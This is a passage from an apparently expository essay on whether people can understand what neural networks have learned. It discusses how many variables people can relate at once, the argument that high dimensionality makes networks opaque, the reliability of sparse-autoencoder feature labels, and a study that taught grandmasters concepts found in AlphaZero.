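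The researchers tested whether more computation would help by allowing the models up to 16,384 tokens. This raised accuracy by only 2–3% on the row sums and the sums of four, which they take as evidence that the difficulty comes from the number of variables, not from too few steps. But this limit may still have been too low for some of these problems. Testing all 256 patterns on a single row takes 256 × 7 = 1,792 additions, and a model that writes them out needs several tokens for each. Faster methods exist, but the models may not have found them.

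The biology scores have another possible explanation. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right groups. If a model has a 77% chance of judging each group correctly, independently of the others, it will get all four groups right about 35% of the time (0.77⁴), but all 25 right only about 0.1% of the time (0.77²⁵). The measured scores fell no more steeply than this, from 35% to 1%, so the fall could occur even if the model considered the groups one by one.

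These models did worse on REL when more values affected an answer, but this does not establish that they could relate only four values, or any other number, in one step.

Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) show in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* that accuracy can fall even when each step stays simple. They gave people and five models a list of relationships among six people and asked questions such as who Amber's parent's friend is. The answer was a person in some trials and a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)), in others.

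With two relationships in the chain, the 32 people in the final sample averaged 77%, and the models, all from 2024 and 2025, averaged 93.0%. Evelo and colleagues tested only the models on longer chains. With five relationships, the models' average fell to 82.4%, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% to 92.8%, and Llama 3.3 fell from 88.4% to 68.8%. A solver can follow these chains one link at a time, and each link relates only two people, so a longer chain adds steps and chances to make a mistake but doesn't add variables to any step.

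## When many dimensions make the gap look too large

What a neural network has learned is hard to understand, but not because the network works in thousands of dimensions. The common argument that these dimensions make understanding impossible also overstates the difficulty.

### The argument from high dimensionality

A well-known version comes from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists Burrell's three sources of opacity as deliberate secrecy, the gap between people who write code and people who don't, and the scale of machine learning itself. Hatherley's thesis on AI in medicine, *Data over dialogue* (2023), quotes Burrell's explanation that the opacity from scale comes from a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

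Spam filtering is one of Burrell's examples. *SPAM* (2011) describes a common type of filter, the support vector machine. In its simplest form, it gives each word in a dictionary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email and subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose "free" has a weight of 1.2, "click" 0.9 and "meeting" −1.5, the fixed amount is 1, and a positive score means spam. An email with "free" and "click" scores 1.2 + 0.9 − 1 = 1.1, so the filter blocks it. If the email also contains "meeting", the score falls to −0.4 and the filter lets it through. This is easy to follow with three words, but a real dictionary has thousands. A person who asks why the filter blocked an email may expect a reason such as "the sender wants your bank details", but gets a long list of small weights.

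The argument seems even stronger for language models. Their output depends on thousands of activations at once, and training adjusts these to reduce errors, whether or not they match any human concept. Since people can relate only about four variables, any explanation they can grasp seems to leave out most of what the model uses. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might need less than a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short explanation were possible, developers could probably have built a much simpler model. Compression also tends to lose rare cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

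*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) similarly concludes that, for models in general, explanations people can follow often hide how the model works, while accurate ones are too hard for them to understand. It attributes this to several causes, including the number of parameters, high-dimensional optimisation and dense interactions between layers. Of these, only interactions can increase the number of variables a person must consider together.

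*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, applies the argument to models that reason by passing activation vectors back to their own early layers instead of writing text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while a vector of several thousand numbers could carry over 1,000 times as much. According to the scenario, people would probably find such vectors hard to interpret, unlike English words. Researchers would lose something valuable if models stopped writing out their reasoning. But the number of dimensions cannot be the whole reason the vectors would be hard to interpret, because a language model also turns every English word it reads into a vector of thousands of numbers.

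Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical version of the argument in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and start by counting the possible distinctions. If a layer has N possible states, there are 2ᴺ ways to divide them into those that have a property and those that don't. For example, three units that are each on or off have 8 states and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible properties.

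Of these 256 properties, 218 depend on all three units, and the proportion approaches 100% as the number of units grows. A property picked at random from a large layer would almost certainly relate too many variables for a person to process. But the properties a network learns in training are not random picks, and Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most possible properties are arbitrary divisions that no model uses. Their count establishes that a network can represent concepts too complex for people, but not how many it has learned.

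### Olah's reply

Olah's 2022 comparison of activations to computer memory contains a reply to the argument. Olah also starts from the fact that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody could understand a network by going through them all. But the memory of an ordinary program is high-dimensional too, and programmers can understand it by dividing it into variables they can think about separately.

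This saves an enormous amount of work if the variables do not interact strongly. Suppose ten variables, each with ten possible values, determine an output. They have 10¹⁰, or ten billion, combinations. The amount of information a person needs depends on the interaction order:

- If the effects of the variables simply add up, 10 × 10 = 100 numbers describe the whole function, one for each value of each variable.
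- If every pair of variables also has a joint effect, the 45 pairs add up to 45 × 100 = 4,500 numbers.
- If every group of three does too, the 120 groups add up to 120 × 1,000 = 120,000 more.
- If all ten variables interact in an arbitrary way, a person may need all ten billion.

Dividing memory into pieces can also fail completely. For example, if a program stored a hidden bit as the parity of two random bits, someone who studied each of those two bits separately would learn nothing about the hidden bit.

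Olah allows that variables can be related to one another. In the statement y = x + 5, for example, the meaning of x and y comes from how the program uses them. The reply works only if each variable keeps its meaning whatever values the others have, and each operation involves only a few variables.

AI Frontiers doubts that neural networks are like this. It describes them as complex systems with "countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components", in which the whole is more than the sum of its parts. Weak interactions can matter if there are enough of them. A set of 4,096 features has about 8.4 million pairs. If each pair's joint effect accounted for 1/2,000 as much variance as one feature's separate effect, the pairs would still account for about half of the total. Including them would make the description much longer, but nobody would have to consider more than two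 features and their effect at a time.

The evidence on how strongly features interact is mixed. Before the final softmax, the digit-recognition network that Owen and Hoyt studied used its pixels mostly alone or in combinations of two or three, but it was a small network. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to carry out one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those neurons performed worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. The months of work suggest that the explanation is long, but the drop in performance is a more serious problem for Olah's reply because it suggests that a part's role can depend on its context.

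AI Frontiers recommends a different approach, representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. They have used it to make models more honest, for example. If it works, a property can involve many activations and still be simple enough for people to name and control.

### One property and 4,096 activations

The image-recognition network VGG-16 has a layer of 4,096 activations just before its output. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, used weighted sums of these activations to predict properties such as how round or how green an object is. A score for roundness has the form

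score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆

where each a is an activation and each w is a fixed weight. As an invented example, suppose that for a picture of a ball, half of the 4,096 products average +0.002 and the other half average −0.001. The score is 2,048 × 0.002 − 2,048 × 0.001 = 2.048. If any score above 1 counts as round, the ball is round.

The result is a unary predicate, a relation with one argument that is either true or false of each object. "Round", for example, is true of the ball and false of a brick. The score is computed from 4,096 activations but depends on only one direction in activation space. Computing it from 8,192 activations would not add an argument. "Rounder than" has two arguments because it relates two objects, such as the ball and an orange.

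For someone checking the network's arithmetic, the variables are instead the 4,096 activations and the score, which form a relation with 4,097 arguments even after reduction. But the terms do not interact, as in any sum, so a person who keeps a running total relates only three variables in each step.

The weighted sums are approximations that explained more than 75% of the variation in every property, and more than 85% in most. Mahner and colleagues had derived the properties from the same layer, which makes the close fit less surprising. As with any successful probe, the fit does not show that the network uses these properties to recognise objects.

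### Similarity judgements with tens of dimensions

Mahner and colleagues derived the properties by giving people and VGG-16 the same task, choosing the odd one out of three pictures. People made 4.7 million choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. For the network, the researchers measured how similar two pictures were by taking the dot product of their activations. The odd one out was the picture that wasn't in the most similar pair.

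With only two activations, an apple might be (3, 1), an orange (2, 2) and a hammer (0, 3). The similarity of the apple and the orange is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. For the orange and the hammer it is 6, and for the apple and the hammer it is 3. The apple and the orange are the most similar pair, so the hammer is the odd one out. The researchers made 20 million such choices for the network, using 24,102 pictures of the same objects.

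They then looked for small sets of dimensions that could predict the choices. People's choices needed 68 dimensions and the network's needed 70, so by this measure the network's representation of these objects is hardly more complex than a person's. The network's 70 dimensions captured 84% of the variation in similarity between pictures, although the layer has 4,096 units.

The two numbers are close partly because the method favoured small sets of dimensions for both. A similar number of dimensions also doesn't guarantee similar concepts. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as whether an object is related to food, while more of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Some pairs of human and network dimensions matched well, with correlations of up to 0.80, but others matched poorly, and the correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.55.

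Human judgements of similarity also show why dimensions shouldn't be treated as variables. If each of the 68 dimensions were a variable that people had to relate to all the others, choosing the odd one out would involve 17 times as many variables as the limit of about four, yet people do it easily. Recordings from monkeys' brains likewise showed many dimensions for only three variables.

Language models can match people's choices closely too. In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B written descriptions of the objects and used its activations to predict which picture people would choose. The predictions were right 63.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The estimated maximum was 67.7%, because people do not always agree with one another. Predicting brain activity also seems to need relatively few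 dimensions. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) found that predictions based on language models stopped improving after tens of dimensions, although this may be because brain recordings are too coarse to show more.

### What survives of Burrell's argument

Burrell is right that a person cannot follow a large spam filter's calculation in their head. But the simple filter described above has no interactions, so the obstacle is the calculation's length.

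The same is true of the roundness score. Working it out takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,095 additions, which is almost 23 hours of mental arithmetic at ten seconds each. Someone who got each step right 99.9% of the time would have about a 0.03% chance of finishing without a mistake. Looking only at the largest terms may not help, because if all the terms are about the same size, the ten largest make up only 0.24% of the total.

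Researchers who study interpretable models have terms for this distinction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output, and decomposable if its parts can be understood independently. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) notes that even a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, stops being simulatable when it has too many inputs. It stops being decomposable when its inputs have been heavily processed, because people no longer know what each one means.

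A long sum is straightforward to handle. A computer can calculate it, and a person can check any part of it. Because the effects are additive, the person can also group the terms into subtotals, such as one for all the words about money in an email and another for all the words about urgency.

Unfamiliar variables are a separate obstacle. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) gives the example of psychiatry, where specialists traditionally choose measurements they already understand, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. A neural network learns its own variables and spreads them over many activations. Even one such variable can be hard to understand, and the remedy is to learn what it means rather than split it up. Mahner and colleagues, for example, showed people the pictures that scored highest on each dimension and asked them to name the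 dimension.

This may not work for some variables. Olah is dissatisfied with definitions that require a feature to be something people can describe, because they exclude features people don't understand. Pierucci and colleagues add that most methods start from a human concept and look for it in the network, so these methods are bound to find familiar concepts. They suggest studying unfamiliar features by locating them, measuring when they are active and changing them, even before anyone can say what they mean.

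A rule can also be short, use familiar variables and still make no sense to people. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call such rules nonintuitive and distinguish them from inscrutable ones, which people cannot understand even when they can inspect them. Suppose a lender's model gives lower scores to people who apply at night. Everyone can understand the rule, but they may not know why it predicts anything or whether it is fair. They would not learn this from a clearer description of the rule. Selbst and Barocas argue that explaining why the rule is what it is requires records of how the developers built the model.

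None of these remedies is enough for a concept with too many interacting variables. The five-way interactions in the 2005 experiment had only five inputs and fitted on one graph, yet the academics did no better than chance. Doing the arithmetic for them would not have shown how the variables fit together, and subtotals would not have helped because the effect of each variable depended on all the others. A person needs a way to divide such a concept into simpler relations or to merge some of its variables into a chunk.

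### Recognising the error

The clearest sign of this error is a claim that a concept is too complex for people to understand, supported only by a layer's width, a parameter count or an amount of information. These numbers are the same for the easiest concepts in the model as for the hardest. Another sign is the use of "high-dimensional" or "distributed" to mean "full of interactions". The roundness score is distributed over 4,096 activations but has no interactions. A third sign is the assumption that a concept must relate many variables because nobody has named it yet.

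To see the error, we can ask how many of these numbers a person has to consider together in a single step. For the roundness score, the answer is three, even if the person does all the arithmetic. For the vectors in *AI 2027*, the answer would depend on what the model used them to represent, and we could not determine it from their length.

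## When few dimensions make the gap look too small

A concept that lies along a single direction and has a two-word label can look easier to understand than it is. The direction may be the output of a computation with many inputs, but it holds only the result. In this respect it resembles a chunk, such as a speedometer reading.

A driver can break a speedometer reading down into distance over time, V = s/t, but someone given a label for a network's feature has no such formula and may not realise that one is missing.

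### A feature with five inputs

Suppose a network uses five sensors to monitor a machine's heat, vibration, noise, pressure and load. Each sensor is either high or low. One of the network's features is active only when an odd number of sensors are high, and its activation equals that number. A single-row probe can read this feature, so its representational dimensionality is one. But whether the feature is active depends on the parity of five bits, a relation with six arguments and an interaction order of five.

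To label a feature, a person or a language model usually looks at the cases that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. The 11 strongest cases here have three or five high sensors, so "most sensors are high" fits them all. It does not fit all 32 combinations:

| High sensors | Combinations | Activation | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | No |
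| 2 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | Yes |

The label is wrong for 10 of the 32 combinations, and it is worse at predicting what happens when one sensor changes. Changing any one sensor always switches the feature on or off. The label predicts this switch for only 30 of the 80 pairs of combinations that differ in one sensor, those with two high sensors in one combination and three in the other.

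A test of the label can hide these mistakes. If the test uses only the 11 strongest active combinations, the label is right for all of them and for 11 of the 16 inactive combinations, so its average accuracy across the two groups is 84%. If the test uses all 16 active combinations, the average falls to 69%.

The label also makes the concept seem simpler than it is, because it treats each high sensor as a vote. Someone who knew the real rule could still follow it by counting the sensors one at a time. But if the feature were active for an arbitrary 16 of the 32 combinations, there might be no such shortcut, and a short label would not show whether one existed.

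### Are features the right units?

There is good evidence that networks represent many properties as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is the further claim that networks represent everything they compute with in this way, and that a person can understand each direction on its own. If so, a long enough list of labelled features would fully describe a network.

One reason for doubt is that some variables have meaning only within a procedure. Suppose a network repeats an operation four times and represents the count along one direction. The count describes nothing in the network's input or output text, so nobody could work out its meaning from examples of text alone. Networks may also use knowledge that no direction represents. A chess program can choose a move by searching millions of positions, without storing a reason for the choice anywhere.

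A larger dictionary does not necessarily help. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a dictionary with room for nine might learn a separate feature for each coloured shape, such as "red circle". All nine labels would be accurate, yet the list would not show that colour and shape vary separately.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, ask how networks combine features into relations. Adding the features for "duck" and "capybara" gives the same vector whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. A network could keep the two scenes apart by transforming each vector according to its role before adding them:

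r = Ax + By

Here x is the animal on top, y is the animal below, and A and B are fixed matrices. A sparse dictionary trained on such sums would probably find two directions for "duck", one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. Someone who did not know about the two roles could mistake the echo features for unrelated concepts.

A network that multiplied the vectors could produce a separate direction for every ordered pair of concepts, which is a million directions for 1,000 concepts. If each concept appears independently in one out of 1,000 passages, a particular pair appears in about one in a million, so the dictionary may never learn it. Wattenberg and Viégas call information that these methods miss "dark matter".

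They also discuss evidence that some language models link tokens by giving them matching tags. In "Anna lives in Paris and Ben lives in Rome", the vectors for "Anna" and "Paris" would share one tag, and those for "Ben" and "Rome" another. The tags could be different in another text, so no tag has a fixed meaning that a label could describe. The relation is in the match between the two tokens' tags, so a dictionary that processes one token at a time can miss it.

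Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural, and they also see reason for hope. Earlier researchers found separate features for prepositions in scientific texts and prepositions in discussions of poetry. If such features are products of simpler ones, a method that factored them could replace a million pairs with 1,000 concepts and a rule for combining them.

Feature-based methods can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. A researcher looking for one dangerous concept in a model needs only that concept to have a direction. The strong hypothesis matters when the researcher wants to guarantee that a list of the model's features includes every dangerous concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) add that a feature can help control a model even when researchers are wrong about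 the feature's role in the model's computation.

These are good reasons to keep using features, but people can use a feature for control without understanding the concept it represents. A person who wants to learn the concept from the feature depends on the feature's label.

### How well labels predict activation

Dictionaries can have millions of features, so language models now write most of the labels. Another model then uses each label to predict when the feature is active.

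*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested Neuronpedia-style labels for ten features from each of four layers in three language models. Neuronpedia is a public website that collects features and their labels. One test measured how well the labels predicted activation on existing text, and scores by layer ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. The other measured how reliably new text written to fit the label activated the feature, and scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.75, with an average of 0.30.

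One feature's label described negative contractions with "n't", but the feature activated only for "can't", not for "don't" or "won't". It depended on both the ending and the verb before it, and the label left out the verb.

Han and colleagues found this by having a language model propose several explanations, write text to test each one, and revise them based on the measured activations. Their labels averaged 0.59 on newly written text. The labels improved less on existing text, where scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.83.

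Existing text is a weak test of a label because its properties tend to occur together. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that is active for "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the data, the label "Tom" gets a perfect score. When the researchers compared their labels with exact text patterns, about half were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labelled "belt". The label did well on natural text but was poor for generating new examples.

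*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features that did not activate on any of the new passages written to match them, even though their labels scored above 0.9 on a standard test. Three of them may have failed to activate because the key words came at the very start of the passage. The paper also shows features with low label scores that seem easy to interpret, so a low score does not prove that a feature is meaningless.

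Labels based on the strongest activations can also be too narrow. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature's strongest activations came from passages about nuclear weapons, while weaker ones came from mentions of troops, attacks and threats.

### Scores that do not depend on the label

A high score is evidence for a label only if a scorer could not have achieved it without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test in which a language model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In the stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2, inactive passages averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9. A rule that counted the marks, given how many each inactive passage should have, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages. The language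 models, which had the labels, were right 83.8% of the time.

The labels still carried information. Chen removed the clues and had a model predict the activations of 49 features on natural text. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when the model used the correct labels, and 0.013 when it used labels from other features. A correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation, though some of the shortfall may be due to the model that made the predictions.

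Comparisons with random dictionaries also show that a high score can mean little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), trained dictionaries scored 0.90 on a label-based measure of interpretability, and partly random ones scored 0.87.

An accurate label may still fit more than one feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that human experts had labelled. The experts used only 235 different labels and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". On average, knowing a feature's label narrowed the possibilities only to the equivalent of about seven equally likely features. Some of the experts' notes recorded a second variable that the label omitted, such as the context (for example, algebra or scientific texts) in which a "plural nouns" feature was active.

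A label can also describe when a feature is active without describing what it does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examined a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Such disclaimers became rarer both when the researchers strongly suppressed the feature and when they strongly amplified it. If the feature produced disclaimers, amplifying it should not have made them rarer.

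### Testing "reasoning" features

The most demanding of these tests examined features that researchers had associated with reasoning. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 features that best separated step-by-step solutions from ordinary text, for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Words such as "wait" and "therefore" are typical of step-by-step solutions, so the features might have represented these words instead of the reasoning.

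The researchers inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This alone significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination.

They then tested 248 of the remaining features with examples written by a language model, and none passed. Some examples imitated the style of reasoning without containing any, such as a complaint about a coffee machine that began with "Okay, the biggest issue". These counted against the "reasoning" label if they produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning text. Other examples were paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. These counted against the label if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

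The test is strict enough that a feature could have tracked reasoning in most texts and still failed it. Ma and colleagues also point out that the models may represent reasoning across many features. They conclude only that these single features did not reliably represent it.

They suggest why sparse dictionaries might favour simple cues. Suppose text with reasoning always adds 1 to the activation along a "wait" direction, while the reasoning itself varies so much that its contribution is spread over 100 other directions, typically about 0.1 on each. A common way to enforce sparsity shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue's coefficient falls to 0.8, but about 95% of the others become zero.

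This model is simplified, but it matters for any judgement based on counting dimensions. A researcher might find a one-dimensional "reasoning" feature because the method kept a one-dimensional cue and discarded the complicated part.

### Few variables, but unfamiliar ones

A person can count the variables correctly and still underestimate the gap if some of them are unfamiliar. For example, one feature of the network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 is the cosine of 2π × 14a/113, where a is the number. The seven numbers that activate it most strongly are 0, 8, 105, 16, 97, 24 and 89, and the description "multiples of 8" fits only four of them.

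The pattern makes sense if we place the numbers on a circle. Each increase of one turns the angle by 14/113 of a full circle, or about an eighth, so eight steps bring it almost back to where it started. The number 105 is eight steps before 113, which counts as 0. The angles are related by a simple sum with only three variables, but someone who did not know about the angles would see lists of apparently unrelated numbers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

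Other models may use variables that nobody has identified yet. Sharkey and colleagues argue that if an AI system outperforms human-designed tools in a scientific field, it probably represents something about the world that people do not know. They give protein structure prediction as an example. Suppose such a model's prediction depended on two unfamiliar variables, p and q. A person could learn that the protein folds in a certain way only when p is larger than q, and could reason correctly about p and q in the abstract, but could not apply the rule to a new protein.

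*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* illustrates a related difficulty, operand complexity. Language models did worse at finding the largest structure shared by a set of molecules as the molecules grew larger, even though the number of variables stayed the same. The variables were well defined, but their values were hard to find. An unfamiliar variable is difficult for a different reason, because a person does not yet know what to look for.

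The remedy depends on whether familiar variables can define the unfamiliar one. If p is a combination of five measurements that a chemist already knows, the chemist has to learn that relation before treating p as a chunk, so the judgement should include the relation's complexity. If no familiar variables define p, counting variables cannot show how hard p would be to learn. A person might have to learn to recognise it from examples.

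### Checking a label

A label is suspect if it rests only on a feature's strongest activations, if many other features share it, or if its author had to qualify it with "mainly" or "sometimes". Lamsiyah and colleagues consider selected examples alone to be weak evidence for a label. The evidence is stronger, in their view, if the label also holds up against counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

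The simplest check is to change one input at a time. If the label "most sensors are high" were correct, a feature that is active with three sensors high would stay active when a fourth goes high. The feature switches off, so this one test is enough to reject the label. For text, a researcher can replace only "can't" with "don't" in a sentence, or reword the sentence without changing its meaning.

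*From Input to Output* (2026) combines two such checks: whether text that fits the label activates the feature, and whether similar text just outside the label leaves it inactive. Both are necessary, but they can still miss part of a concept. If someone labelled the sensor feature "all five sensors are high", the label would get a perfect score because the feature is active in the one case that fits and inactive in the five closest cases, where four sensors are high. But the label would miss 15 of the 16 active combinations. A researcher therefore also needs to sample weak and moderate activations.

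McCann proposes testing whether a label identifies a single feature by using texts that activate either that feature or a similar one, but not both. The label passes if a reader can use it to tell the two kinds of text apart. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly uses, for each feature, up to 50 examples in which that feature is inactive but a similar one is active. Chen's comparison with shuffled labels shows whether a score depends on the label at all.

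A label that passes these checks predicts activation, but it can still contain an unfamiliar variable. To check for this, one can ask how a person would measure or observe each variable in a new case. If the only way is to run the network, the person does not yet have the concept, however few variables it relates.

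## Checking the judgement on people

Counting the variables in a concept gives a prediction about whether people can grasp it. Researchers can test the prediction by teaching people the concept and then asking them about new cases, because people may remember the answers to cases from the lesson.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used three types of question that suit this purpose. People predicted what a system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the system's rule, or decided whether changing one input would change the result. The third type tests a relation most directly, because the answer depends on how the changed input combines with the others. People also answered these questions correctly less often than the prediction questions.

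### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for concepts that people might not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

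The researchers searched two layers near the output, numbered 19 and 23. Each layer's activations form an 8 × 8 grid with 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in all. According to Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), AlphaZero first played 1,308 games against itself, and the researchers then picked out 3,974 positions in which two late versions of the program chose different moves.

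For each position, AlphaZero's look-ahead search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a concept vector that gives the activations a higher score along the preferred line than along the worse ones. Suppose a layer's activations were (4, 1, 2) after the preferred move and (1, 1, 3) after a worse one. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives them scores of 4 and 1, so it separates the two. Many other vectors would too, so the method chooses the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero.

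The researchers then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. This version chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

A final filter removed concepts that human games already seemed to contain. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They derived a list of perpendicular directions from each set of activations, then measured how closely a weighted sum of the first k directions could match the concept vector. For example, if the concept vector is (1, 1) and the first human direction is (1, 0), the closest match is (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If AlphaZero's first direction points along (1, 1), the error is 0. A concept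 passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k tested. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

### Teaching the grandmasters

All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts in three phases. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

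| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(For the fourth player, the journal article prints 7 of 15 after the lesson, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points and the 44% in the thesis both fit 7 of 16.)

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 (46%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

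### What the two kinds of evidence show

The novelty filter measures dimensionality. In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269, about 5% higher than the 7,857 for positions from human games. In layer 23, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The rank of the network's input was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games (728 compared with 730), so the extra dimensions did not come from more varied positions.

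These figures support the claim that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. But they describe what people have played, which may differ from what people know or could learn, since a player might understand an idea and rarely have the chance to use it. The figures also don't measure how many variables a new concept relates.

The teaching results are more direct evidence about difficulty. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, a layer with 16,384 entries can hold concepts that people can learn from a few examples. That would count against the argument that a wide layer puts a concept out of people's reach. But the study can't show whether concepts with more dimensions are harder to learn, because its method represents every concept as a single direction.

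The study's measures don't include the number of variables either. Sparsity counts entries of the concept vector, teachability measures another program's progress, and novelty compares directions.

The closest thing to a list of variables is a graph that links AlphaZero's concepts to known ones, such as control of space or king safety. Schut and colleagues built it by predicting some concepts' scores from weighted sums of other concepts' scores. A link therefore shows that two concepts tend to occur in the same positions, but not that their effects depend on each other. The graph has 29% of all possible links, far too many to serve as a list of what a player must consider.

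One of the puzzles shows why counting by hand is also difficult. AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. In one continuation White later sacrifices the queen, which is good for White if the pawn is on h6 and loses if it is not. The sacrifice, the pawn's position and the outcome form a relation among three variables.

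But that relation belongs to one line of play in one puzzle. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to advance a pawn that shelters White's own king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what such examples have in common. Until someone identifies what they share, nobody can name the variables, and they must be named before they can be counted.

Grandmasters also know many chess patterns, which they can use as chunks, so their success with a concept would be weak evidence that ordinary players could learn it.

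### The missing control group

Schut writes in the thesis that the study did not measure, as a baseline, how much the grandmasters improved on concepts they had not been taught. The grandmasters may have learned something more general, such as looking for the kind of move a chess program would play. Schut doubts that this effect was large, because top players already work extensively with chess programs.

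An artificial student trained on a concept's puzzles improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which is good evidence that the puzzles taught something specific. But the student trained on the puzzles also got better at random positions, so some of its learning was general. The tests on the grandmasters can't separate these two kinds of learning. The researchers could have separated them by also testing each player on the concepts taught only to the other players.

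Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers divided the puzzles between the phases at random, and with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, the second set could well have been easier. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the gains were whole numbers totalling 11, with eight concepts up, three unchanged and two down, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice that minimum. A cruder test that ignores the size of the gains gives weaker evidence against chance. If each of the ten changes were equally likely to be up or down, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

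The results may also understate what the players learned, because in the final phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which is fair.

### Predicting simple models

Larger experiments have tested whether people can predict what a model will do when they can see how it works. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) argues that people can generally do this only if the model has few features and the relationship between them is simple. These are separate conditions, and most of the evidence concerns the number of features.

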